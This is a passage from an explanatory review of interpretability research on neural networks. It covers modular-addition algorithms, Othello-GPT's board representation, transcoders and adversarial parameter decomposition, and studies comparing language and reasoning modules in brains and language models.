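*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the clock and describes another that networks can use, the pizza, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, where a pizza's toppings would be. For 8 and 6, the halfway point is at 210°, and doubling this angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 again. The clock has to multiply its inputs, which the attention mechanism can do, while the pizza needs only an operation like taking an absolute value, which is easy for ordinary neurons.

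The pizza has a weakness that the clock doesn't share. The numbers 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the clock face, so the point halfway between them is the centre. The point halfway between 11 and 5 is also the centre, although 10 + 4 gives 2 and 11 + 5 gives 4. In general, the pizza's score for an answer c on one circle is

|cos((A − B) / 2)| × cos(A + B − C)

where C is the angle for c. The clock's score is only the second factor. In a pizza network, the score for the correct answer should therefore fall as the two inputs get further apart on the circle.

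Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer with fixed attention but not in one that could learn where to attend. Both networks could do the task with all their circles in place, and the researchers also tested them with all but a few removed. With one circle left, the pizza network got 32.8% of sums right and failed at particular distances between the inputs, as the formula predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because inputs that are opposite each other on one circle may not be opposite on another. The clock network got 100% right with three.

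Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are separate algorithms. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' networks and examined the neurons for each circle as a group. In both networks, the signals entering those neurons formed the disc of averaged points that Zhong and colleagues had associated with the pizza. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and found that the neurons in the supposed clock and pizza designs had almost the same distribution of preferred inputs. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

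Their fourth design received the two numbers side by side instead of adding their representations first, and it kept a separate circular position for each number. Adding these two positions together produces the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count all four designs as versions of one solution. That grouping seems reasonable, but the addition loses information. The disc maps 10 + 4 and 11 + 5 to the same point, even though their separate positions differ.

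*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general description, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, although the groups don't have sharp boundaries, and the correct answer is the candidate common to all the groups. The theory predicts that the number of circles a network needs will grow only with the logarithm of the divisor, and the researchers confirmed this for several network designs.

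The disagreement is partly about how detailed the description of an algorithm should be. In Marr's terms, the networks solve the same problem and share a general strategy, but they differ in some of their representations. The general description correctly predicts how many circles a network will learn, but predicting which sums fail when only one circle is left requires the more detailed description.

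In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out how individual neurons contribute to this strategy. They trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 23. Each neuron settled on one of 11 possible frequencies, each corresponding to a different circle. Its output supported the correct answer but also contained errors that depended on the angle at which it responded most. The angles of neurons with the same frequency were spread evenly around the circle, so most of the errors cancelled.

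In a version where neurons square their inputs, the sum over all the neurons gives full support to x + y and half as much to 2x and 2y. For 3 and 5, the network would give more support to 8 than to 6 or 10, although no single neuron could pick out 8. Each neuron's frequency depends largely on its random starting weights, so two networks can have quite different neurons and still work in the same way.

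### Board states in Othello

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A person given only a list of moves would need to keep track of the board to name a legal next one. Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves without being given the rules or shown a board.

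The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the original 2023 experiments, in which Li and colleagues trained probes that could decode the contents of every square from the network's activations. They then altered the activations to change a probe's output, for example from a black disc to a white one. The network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board instead of the real one. This is much better evidence than the probes alone, which were non-linear and might have computed some of the board themselves.

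Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes were enough if they labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so a linear probe for colour would have to combine whether the disc is "mine" with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. The network had the expected intermediate representation, but the first investigators had described it by colour instead of relative to the player to move.

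The result also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the models had learned similar features of the board. This evidence comes from reading the models' internal representations, and it makes it less likely that the board representation is peculiar to one network.

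It is less clear how a network gets from the board to a legal move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. The study uses decision trees to look for neurons that follow simple rules. One rule might be that a move to an empty corner is legal if the next square is "yours" and the one after that is "mine". A neuron that follows such a rule could carry out part of the second step, so finding local rules isn't evidence against a board representation.

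Local rules would count against the two-step account if they let the network predict moves without using the board, for example by favouring one square whenever the opponent has just played on another. A network with such rules could make legal moves in most games but fail in unusual positions. One way to check is to compare its predictions after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position with the same player to move. A network that uses the board should predict the same legal moves after both.

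The same test applies to maps. A network trained to predict turns from records of taxi journeys might suggest a legal turn almost every time, yet treat a street as open or closed depending on how the taxi reached the junction. No single map would fit its predictions, and they might fail after a detour. Legal turns, like legal moves, are therefore weak evidence for a coherent internal map. Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is a stronger test, because the predicted moves changed to fit the new position. But the edits show only that the network uses its representation of the edited squares, and it could still rely on shortcuts for some moves.

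## Finding a network's parts without naming their functions first

Researchers who looked for a carry, a board square or an "inside" subroutine had to name it before they could test for it. Training a weight mask also requires a named function, such as addition. Some researchers now use an optimisation to divide the network into parts without specifying what any part is for, then work out each part's function from the inputs on which it matters. This could reveal steps that nobody would have thought to propose. But the optimisation will produce parts even if the network isn't organised that way, so researchers also have to show that the division reflects the network's own structure.

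### Dividing up the activations

The usual approach divides up a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions sparse features. If a feature is active almost only on passages about Paris, they might label it "Paris".

A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using sparse features. MLP layers are the layers of neurons that alternate with attention layers in a transformer. The features that Lindsey and colleagues traced from Dallas to Austin came from a version whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. Attention layers need a different design because they mix information from different words. In the blog post *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) replaces the whole of GPT-2 with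 three kinds of transcoder, two of them for attention.

A transcoder usually has many more units than the layer it replaces, so it can produce the right outputs by a different calculation. One symptom is feature splitting, where a transcoder with a larger dictionary may replace a general feature for dogs with separate features for dogs in recipes, dogs in news reports and so on. In the extreme case, it could memorise the training data with one feature per example.

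Good features also don't guarantee readable connections. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that features must share a limited number of dimensions, so the calculated weight between two features can be large even if they are never active together. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, objects to the whole approach because researchers end up studying a second trained model when the original neurons may be clear enough.

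### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead. The weights between two layers form a matrix W, which turns incoming activations x into outgoing activations Wx. The method rewrites the matrix as a sum of pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, so its output always lies along the direction u, scaled by how far the incoming activations point along the direction v.

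Any matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* explains that the method chooses among them by assuming that a network uses only a small part of its machinery on any one input. The interpretability company Goodfire gives the example of a model whose weights encode that Paris is the capital of France. On a prompt that doesn't need this fact, removing the pieces that hold it should make no difference.

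The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate which pieces of the network mattered on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced its successor, which learns to predict how far each piece can be removed and tests them by removing pieces at random. One test used a toy network that compresses five inputs into two neurons. Goodfire reports that the method started with 20 pieces, found one for each input and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing.

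Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues then applied a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). This method tries random removals and also searches for the most damaging ones.

### What the pieces have to satisfy

Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements for splitting a network's weights into parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. Removing any combination of the other parts should leave the output for that input unchanged. Each part should also be simple.

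A made-up layer shows how these requirements select a decomposition. The layer takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs a + b and a − b. Suppose it receives only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). One decomposition has a piece for each input, where piece A turns a into (a, a) and piece B turns b into (b, −b). Another has a piece for each output, where piece C computes a + b and piece D computes a − b.

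| Input | Correct output | Piece A | Piece B | Piece C | Piece D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |

Both pairs add up to the same matrix, and all four pieces have rank one. But computing the output for each input takes only one piece from the first pair and both pieces from the second, so the method selects A and B. This choice depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If the layer instead received (1, 1) and (1, −1), the correct outputs would be (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the method would select C and D.

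In a language model, a separate network predicts an importance g for each piece on each token (a word or part of a word). It ranges from 0 for a removable piece to 1 for a necessary one. The method then multiplies each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A necessary piece always stays, while a removable one may be present, absent or partly present. Training adjusts the pieces and the importances together to reduce a weighted sum of five terms:

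- **Weight error** is the squared difference between W and the sum of its pieces.
- **Importance** is the sum of gᵖ over all pieces, averaged over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so this term comes to resemble a count of the pieces in use.
- **Random-mask error** measures how far the model's predictions move when r is random.
- **Adversarial error** measures the same thing when an optimiser chooses r to do as much damage as it can.
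- **Frequency** adds an extra charge for pieces that many tokens need. If n tokens need a piece, the charge is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n).

The frequency term discourages using one piece for two unrelated jobs. If one piece is needed for four tokens, the penalty is 4 × log₂5, or about 9.3. Splitting the jobs between two pieces, each needed for two tokens, reduces the total penalty to 2 × 2 × log₂3, or about 6.3.

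Requiring that pieces be removable in any combination rules out a trivial solution. An optimisation could create a piece for each training example that produces the right output on its own, add a leftover piece so that the total equals W, and mark all but one piece as removable for each example. Removing all the others at once would leave the output intact, but the decomposition would only be a lookup table. It fails the requirement because restoring a few of the removed pieces would ruin the output. The requirement also helps identify backups, which look unnecessary when pieces are removed one at a time.

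Random removals can miss errors that an adversary finds. Suppose 100 pieces thought to be removable each change an output, half by +0.1 and half by −0.1. Removing a random subset typically shifts the output by about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel. An adversary can remove only the negative pieces, which shifts it by 5.

An unrestricted adversary is too strict, however, because circuits that share neurons interfere slightly with one another, and the adversary could add up this normally harmless interference. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary reuse its masks across many texts, so that it has to find systematic faults.

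### Description length

The importance and frequency terms reflect a more general criterion, which is that the best parts give the shortest description of what the network uses on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues apply it explicitly when they group pieces into larger parts, which can span several matrices. For k groups, the cost is

Σ sᵢ × (log₂k + α × rᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the number of tokens that need group i, rᵢ is the number of pieces in the group, and log₂k is the number of bits needed to name one of k groups. The constant α sets how much each piece adds to the description length.

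With 10,000 groups, identifying one takes about 13.3 bits. If the same 100 tokens need two pieces, merging the pieces saves 100 × 13.3 = 1,330 bits, because one identifier now covers both. If 100 tokens need only the first piece and a different 100 need only the second, merging adds 200α, where α is the length that an unneeded piece adds to each token's description.

The researchers rarely used the groups, because single pieces were usually easy enough to interpret. They concede that a short description of the weights in use is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation. Nobody has a general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

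### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of which the researchers decomposed. They allowed 38,912 pieces, and the method used about 10,000. The average token needed 205 of these, or roughly nine per matrix, compared with the 768 needed to describe everything a matrix can do.

The original model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, was 2.71. With all the pieces in place it was 2.72, so they added up to nearly the original weights. The loss was 2.84 with random masks and 2.94 when every piece of zero importance was removed. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. Loss usually falls quickly at first and slowly later, so this comparison makes the damage look larger than it is, but the removed pieces evidently contributed to the model's predictions.

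The adversary did much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in predictions with KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks and 25 after 160 steps. Replacing the predictions with uniform guesses over the model's vocabulary would give at most 10.8, so masking some combinations of supposedly removable pieces makes the model confidently wrong.

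The researchers also compared their pieces with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers. For the same number of active parts, the pieces gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's activations. But when the transcoders were trained on the model's final predictions, as the pieces had been, the best ones raised the loss less than the pieces did, for example by 0.23 instead of 0.42.

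But those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Transcoders trained on clean activations raised the loss by about 3 when their inputs contained errors from earlier transcoders. The pieces raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. Apparently, the pieces matched what each layer does more closely than the transcoders, which had learned to suit one setup.

Feature splitting also seems to be much less of a problem. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the method kept using between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, by the count used for this test. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size.

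### One computation across several heads

Each head in an attention layer controls how much information a word receives from each earlier word. It does this by comparing a query, computed from the current word, with a key, computed from the earlier one. Researchers often study heads one at a time, although a computation can be spread over several of them.

One head in the model's second layer mostly attends to the previous token. In their decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query piece and a key piece that interact most strongly at short distances, in that head and in others. When they removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that normally attended strongly to them. Removing other query pieces had little effect. Treating that one head as a module for looking at the previous token would therefore have missed part of the computation.

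Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and interacts with key pieces for "it" and "there". Together they detect phrases like "it is" and "there seems", mostly in one head and less in another. The detector is crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### From "princess" to "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the parts of the model that this prediction depends on and traced two main paths through them.

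One path carries information about gender. A pair of pieces in the first MLP layer responds to "princess", and the second is also active on female names, among other things. In the last attention layer, a value piece reads this signal and an output piece writes it to the position of "lost", where it makes "her" a more likely prediction. The query and key pieces that direct this transfer are active on almost every token, so the transfer seems to rely on the model's general attention to the previous word. Removing the output piece from the complete model changed its top prediction to "his".

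The other path starts from "lost". Pieces in the third MLP layer detect a verb and make a pronoun more likely.

Six pieces are enough to reproduce these paths. With only those six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, and they also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they are not the whole circuit, because they can't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. When an adversary can switch other pieces partly back on, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005.

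A search that included the adversary kept 150 pieces, and the probability under attack was 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to explain all 150. They suspect that most subnetworks found with learned masks would fail the same test, because those methods check only one way of removing the rest of the network. A small circuit can therefore be enough to produce an answer without fully explaining how the model reaches it.

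### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece has a known function, changing it should have predictable effects. The researchers chose a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and pointed its write direction towards the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to the weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but it disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers also say they picked a favourable case.

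A follow-up on the same model, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, makes a stronger case. The author first tried to remove the model's German while preserving its English by rescaling 16 pieces. This often damaged other languages too, because most of the pieces, according to their labels, responded to foreign text in general. Reversing the sign of the one piece labelled as purely German reduced the model's German to chance and largely spared French and Spanish. Finding the right setting took about four German tokens, compared with 32 for LoRA, although the decomposition had already used plenty of German text.

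The edit also damaged Italian, and on closer inspection the piece was not purely German. Its label was therefore only partly right, though the piece was still useful for controlling the model.

### Whether different inputs use different machinery

The method assumes that each input needs only a few pieces, and training rewards it for finding such pieces, so the count of 205 pieces per token is weak evidence for the assumption on its own. The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 when the other pieces are removed is better evidence, and suggests that the assumption is a fair approximation in this model. But the adversary's success shows that the pieces treated as unnecessary still have some effect.

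Work on neurons gives some independent support. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a Goodfire finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised loss by only 2.9%. The finding was in mixture-of-experts models, which already use only some of their neurons on each token.

However, some parts are in use nearly all the time. The query and key pieces for recent tokens are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. A commenter on the forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* worries that the circuits people most want to understand, such as those behind deception, might also be active on many tokens. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* raises a similar question about whether the method could leave an always-active core that it never splits into parts. The method can find parts that are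 active often, as the recent-token pieces show, but if two mechanisms are always active together, comparing inputs gives no reason to separate them.

### The network's own parts or the method's

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that their pieces are closer to the network than transcoder features are, because the pieces add up to the network's weights and run in its own architecture. These requirements rule out many invented decompositions, but the made-up layer above shows that more than one decomposition can meet them. The choice also depends on the inputs and on how the method defines simplicity.

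One way to check a decomposition is to repeat it from different random starting points. The researchers matched each direction with the most similar one from another run and scored their similarity, with 1 meaning identical.

| Parts compared | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Read directions of pieces | 0.52 |
| Write directions of pieces | 0.48 |
| Whole pieces | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer | 0.81 |
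| Transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.44 |

The whole pieces are far more alike than untrained ones, which score 0.01, but the set differs each time. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Transcoders trained on each layer agree best but are prone to feature splitting, so consistency alone doesn't make a decomposition good. For now, it seems safer to treat a piece as one useful description of the network than as a part that any good method would find.

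In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the weights alone allow too many possible decompositions, so their rival method ties each piece to a sparse feature in the activations. In one test, a language model was given five texts, four on which a piece was active and one on which it wasn't, and had to pick the odd one out. For a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% of the time, the same as chance, with pieces from the adversarial method.

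Bushnaq and colleagues found their pieces about as easy to interpret as standard transcoder features, so the poor result may partly reflect the larger model or the settings. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirements that the pieces add up to the weights and that the network still work when unneeded pieces are removed in any combination. Their pieces are easier to label, but they give less assurance that the network computes in the same way.

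### Cost and scale

Decomposing even this small model took a lot of computation. Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps and about 13 billion tokens, roughly a quarter as many as the model was trained on. Each step included several rounds of the adversary's search. Based on its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

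The announcement nevertheless calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao and colleagues applied their own method to a matrix from Qwen-3-8B, a model more than 100 times larger. They train each matrix's pieces to reproduce that matrix's output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect to need better adversaries and better predictions of importance for larger models. They also point out that their traced paths show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them. A diagram of these paths therefore doesn't contain enough information to run the model.

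## Separate neurons for separate abilities in brains and language models

Many of the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found have narrow functions, such as responding to the first character of an emoticon. Modules might also exist on a much larger scale. A system could use separate parts for language than for arithmetic, or for working out what other people are thinking. Neuroscientists have looked for such divisions in the human brain for decades, and researchers have begun to look for the same ones in language models.

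### Four networks in the human brain

Researchers find the brain's language areas by scanning people while they read sentences and while they read lists of pronounceable nonwords. Both tasks involve looking and paying attention, so areas that respond more to sentences are probably processing language. *The Extended Language Network* (Wolna, Wright and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 772 people. Besides the well-known areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, which are mostly on the left, it found 17 others that respond to both written and spoken language. Most of these also responded more to language than to a hard nonverbal memory task. Together, the language-selective areas filled less than 5% of the brain's grey matter.

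According to *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, the language network doesn't respond to mental arithmetic, music or computer programming. Arithmetic, logic and reading code instead engage the multiple-demand network, a set of areas on both sides of the brain that are active during many kinds of difficult tasks. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* compared the two networks in six versions of a reading task, from passive reading to answering comprehension questions. The language network responded more to sentences than to nonwords in every version, while activity in the multiple-demand network depended much more on the task.

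A third network is active when people reason about other minds, which psychologists call theory of mind. In *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, 43 people listened to stories, watched silent films about characters with thoughts and feelings, or heard a factual text. Activity in the theory-of-mind network followed the characters' mental states with or without words, but followed the factual text only weakly. Activity in the language network followed material with words more strongly than material without them. *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) item analysis of empathy* found that the same theory-of-mind areas were more active for questions about mental states than for questions about facts, in samples of 178 and 130 people.

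The evidence for a separate physical-reasoning network is weaker. In 2016, Fischer and colleagues described a network for predicting how objects behave. *The brain's conversation with itself* compared physical and social reasoning directly and found different areas more active for each. But the paper was about inner speech, and one comparison can't establish that an area specialises in physics.

Researchers study patients with brain damage to find out whether a task depends on a particular brain area. *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* summarises lesion studies in which damage to the language network impaired language but not other abilities. In one of these studies, from 2005, Varley and colleagues described patients who had lost most of their grammar but could still do arithmetic with a nested structure. This is only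 a single dissociation, but a difference in difficulty alone is unlikely to explain it, because the patients could still do complicated sums.

### How selective the networks are

Some patients fit this picture less well. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that people with more severe aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain injury, tend to do worse on complex reasoning tests such as Raven's Matrices, which use visual patterns. We would expect this correlation even if the networks were separate, because a large stroke can damage neighbouring networks together. Varley's patients are harder to explain if arithmetic needs language. However, they show only that a person can do arithmetic without the language network, and a healthy person might still use it. Similarly, the language network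 is active when people look at pictures of events, even though people can understand the events without it.

Imaging results conflict too. In *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, when native signers did a reasoning task, it activated areas on the left that researchers usually count as language areas. Wolna and colleagues warn that a named brain region often contains several areas with different functions, and that averaging over people blurs them together. They therefore locate the language areas in each person separately. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* supports this approach, because the areas that responded to language often closely matched a network mapped in the same person from other data. *Seeing inferences* found that people who drew logical conclusions from silent scenes used a network much like the one for verbal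 reasoning, and concluded that reasoning is not itself linguistic. But *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* reports that researchers still disagree about which regions, and even which side of the brain, support deduction.

*MUC (Memory, Unification, Control) and beyond* raises a deeper objection, arguing that each region in a language network typically takes part in other networks too, so its contribution depends on its connections. *Reviving pragmatic theory of theory of mind* cites an analysis of more than a hundred imaging studies in which theory of mind overlapped with understanding irony and other indirect meanings. That overlap may only mean that understanding indirect meanings requires thinking about the speaker. On balance, brain scans and studies of patients provide good support for separating language from arithmetic, but the boundaries between kinds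 of reasoning are less certain.

### How attribution patching scores a neuron

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the same four divisions in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks, of which 8 tested language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 physical reasoning and 9 social reasoning. Every problem came in two versions with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" requires "are", while "The key on the table" requires "is". In a social task, Ali feels joyful after winning a competition and sad after losing it. The researchers kept only the problems where the model got both versions right.

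They could have tested each neuron by replacing its activation on one version with its activation on the other. But even the smallest model has 1.3 million neurons of the kind they studied, so this would have taken 1.3 million runs for every problem. Attribution patching estimates the effects for all the neurons at once:

score = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the gradient is 0.4. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that distinguishes the two words just as well but has no effect on the verb has a gradient of zero, so its score is also zero. The method assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation, so it can be wrong when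 the change is large.

### Overlap and ablation

For each task, Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the two lists are equally long, they share about 23% of their neurons in the first case and 6% in the second, so even tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons. Still, an algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap came close to reproducing the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

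The researchers then ablated one task's top neurons while the model did a different task, by overwriting them with their activations from the alternative version of the second task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the same domain | Accuracy lost on other domains |
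|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language stands out most clearly. The social result is much weaker, and the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Neither was the reverse comparison, in which ablating other domains' neurons lowered scores on the social tasks by 3.7 points (p = 0.146). The social tasks range from naming an emotion to working out who is whose boss, so they may share few mechanisms.

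Overwriting a neuron in this way does more than remove it, because the new activation pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues also tried replacing activations with their averages in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Ablating language neurons then lowered scores on other language tasks by 6.2 points instead of 19.6, and ablating physical-reasoning neurons lowered scores on other physical tasks by 1.8 points instead of 14.9. Scores in other domains fell by about 0.6 points, so ablation still did more harm within a domain than outside it. But the model could evidently do most of the physical reasoning without those neurons, perhaps because other parts compensated.

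### GPT-2 and shared vocabulary

Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, to check whether the four domains would appear in any model because of how they had written the tasks. GPT-2 got both versions right for 77% of the language problems but for only 3% to 9% of the problems in each reasoning domain. Its reasoning scores were below the 25% expected by chance because it tended to give the same answer to both versions. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap across them, mostly because of the language tasks. Without those tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant.

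So the method doesn't automatically find four domains. The comparison is weaker evidence that the separation depends on being able to reason, because GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models. Its neuron scores may also mean little on tasks where it doesn't distinguish between the two versions.

Shared vocabulary could also explain the overlap, because physical problems mention objects and social ones mention people. Han and colleagues regrouped the tasks using four measures of similarity in wording or meaning. The best of these, a model that compares whole sentences, scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. Being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for each measure. But the effect was much smaller after controlling for sentence similarity (0.14) than for any of the other measures (0.38 to 0.47), so similar prompts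 probably explain some of the overlap. Layout may explain a little more, since seven of the nine physical tasks begin with two solved examples in the same format.

The claim that models match the brain also depends on the choice of domains. Many of the 46 tasks have never been given to people in a brain scanner, and the researchers assigned them to brain networks by the abilities they seem to require.

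### Circuits for language and arithmetic

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared connections instead of neurons. They chose five formal tasks, which concern the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional tasks, which use language for something else, such as remembering which object is in which box. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they scored the connections between attention heads and MLP layers using a refined version of attribution patching. For each task, they then kept just enough of the highest-scoring connections to recover 85% of the model's performance. These circuits contained 0.7% to 3% of all connections on average.

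The human language network responds to both grammar and word meaning. A model organised the same way should use much the same circuit for every formal task, but Hanna and colleagues found a median overlap of only 15% between two formal circuits, and 11% between a formal and a functional one. They then ran each circuit on the other tasks, scoring it 1 if it matched the complete model and 0 if it did no better than the model given the alternative input. The median score was 0.11 for formal circuits on other formal tasks and 0.14 for functional circuits on other functional tasks, but 0.01 and 0.05 when circuits were run on tasks of the other kind. Grouping the tasks by these scores separated formal from functional, although even circuits run on tasks of the same kind typically lost most of the complete model's performance.

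This result is less clear-cut than Han and colleagues' figures of 9.9% and 1.0% for language. The studies used different models, units and cut-offs. Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks are also variations on one rule, that "this" takes a singular noun and "these" a plural one, which should raise the overlap among the language tasks. Both studies support a division between language and other abilities, but a single language module looks doubtful in the smaller models.

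Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, controlled the wording more closely for arithmetic. They gave five models expressions in digits, such as "2 * 1 + 3", and the same expressions in words. The circuits for the two formats were fairly similar, although the formats had few words or symbols in common. The models used a different circuit when they had to spell out the same expression instead of calculating it. Arithmetic and language circuits also did badly on each other's tasks. At least for arithmetic, the separation therefore seems to depend more on the task than on the symbols a model sees. Word problems fell in between, but that result is hard to interpret because the models got only 11% to 37% of them right.

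### Groups of neurons without named tasks

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons without choosing the abilities beforehand. They recorded neuron activity in three Qwen2.5 models while the models processed varied texts, then sorted the neurons and texts into matching groups. Their algorithm moves each neuron to the group that most improves an overall score, does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves. The score is the average activity of neurons on their own group's texts, multiplied by a measure that favours groups of similar size. Without that measure, one group might absorb nearly all the neurons and texts.

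The groups corresponded to recognisable subjects, including programming, mathematics and writing. When the researchers asked for 20 groups instead of 10, programming split into debugging and software development, among others, and writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. A simple classifier identified a text's category from each group's average activity about 82% of the time. But groups from a standard clustering method did almost as well, at 80%, so good classification isn't strong evidence for this particular division.

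The method also puts every neuron in exactly one group, so it would produce separate groups even if most neurons served several subjects. The groups are based on which neurons are active on a text, which doesn't show that the model needs those neurons to process it. The groups are consistent with models having specialised neurons, but they are much weaker evidence than Han and colleagues' ablations.

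### What a list of top neurons leaves out

Two abilities can have different top-scoring neurons and still share most of the neurons they use. Suppose each of two tasks uses 1,000 neurons of its own, with a score of 3 each, and both use the same 9,000 others, with a score of 1 each. The top 1,000 neurons for the two tasks don't overlap, but the shared neurons contribute 9,000 of each task's total score of 12,000, or 75%.

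Something similar seems to happen in real models, though less starkly. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with shorter and longer lists. The overlaps in the table are averages over all six models, and the accuracy losses are for Qwen2.5-32B.

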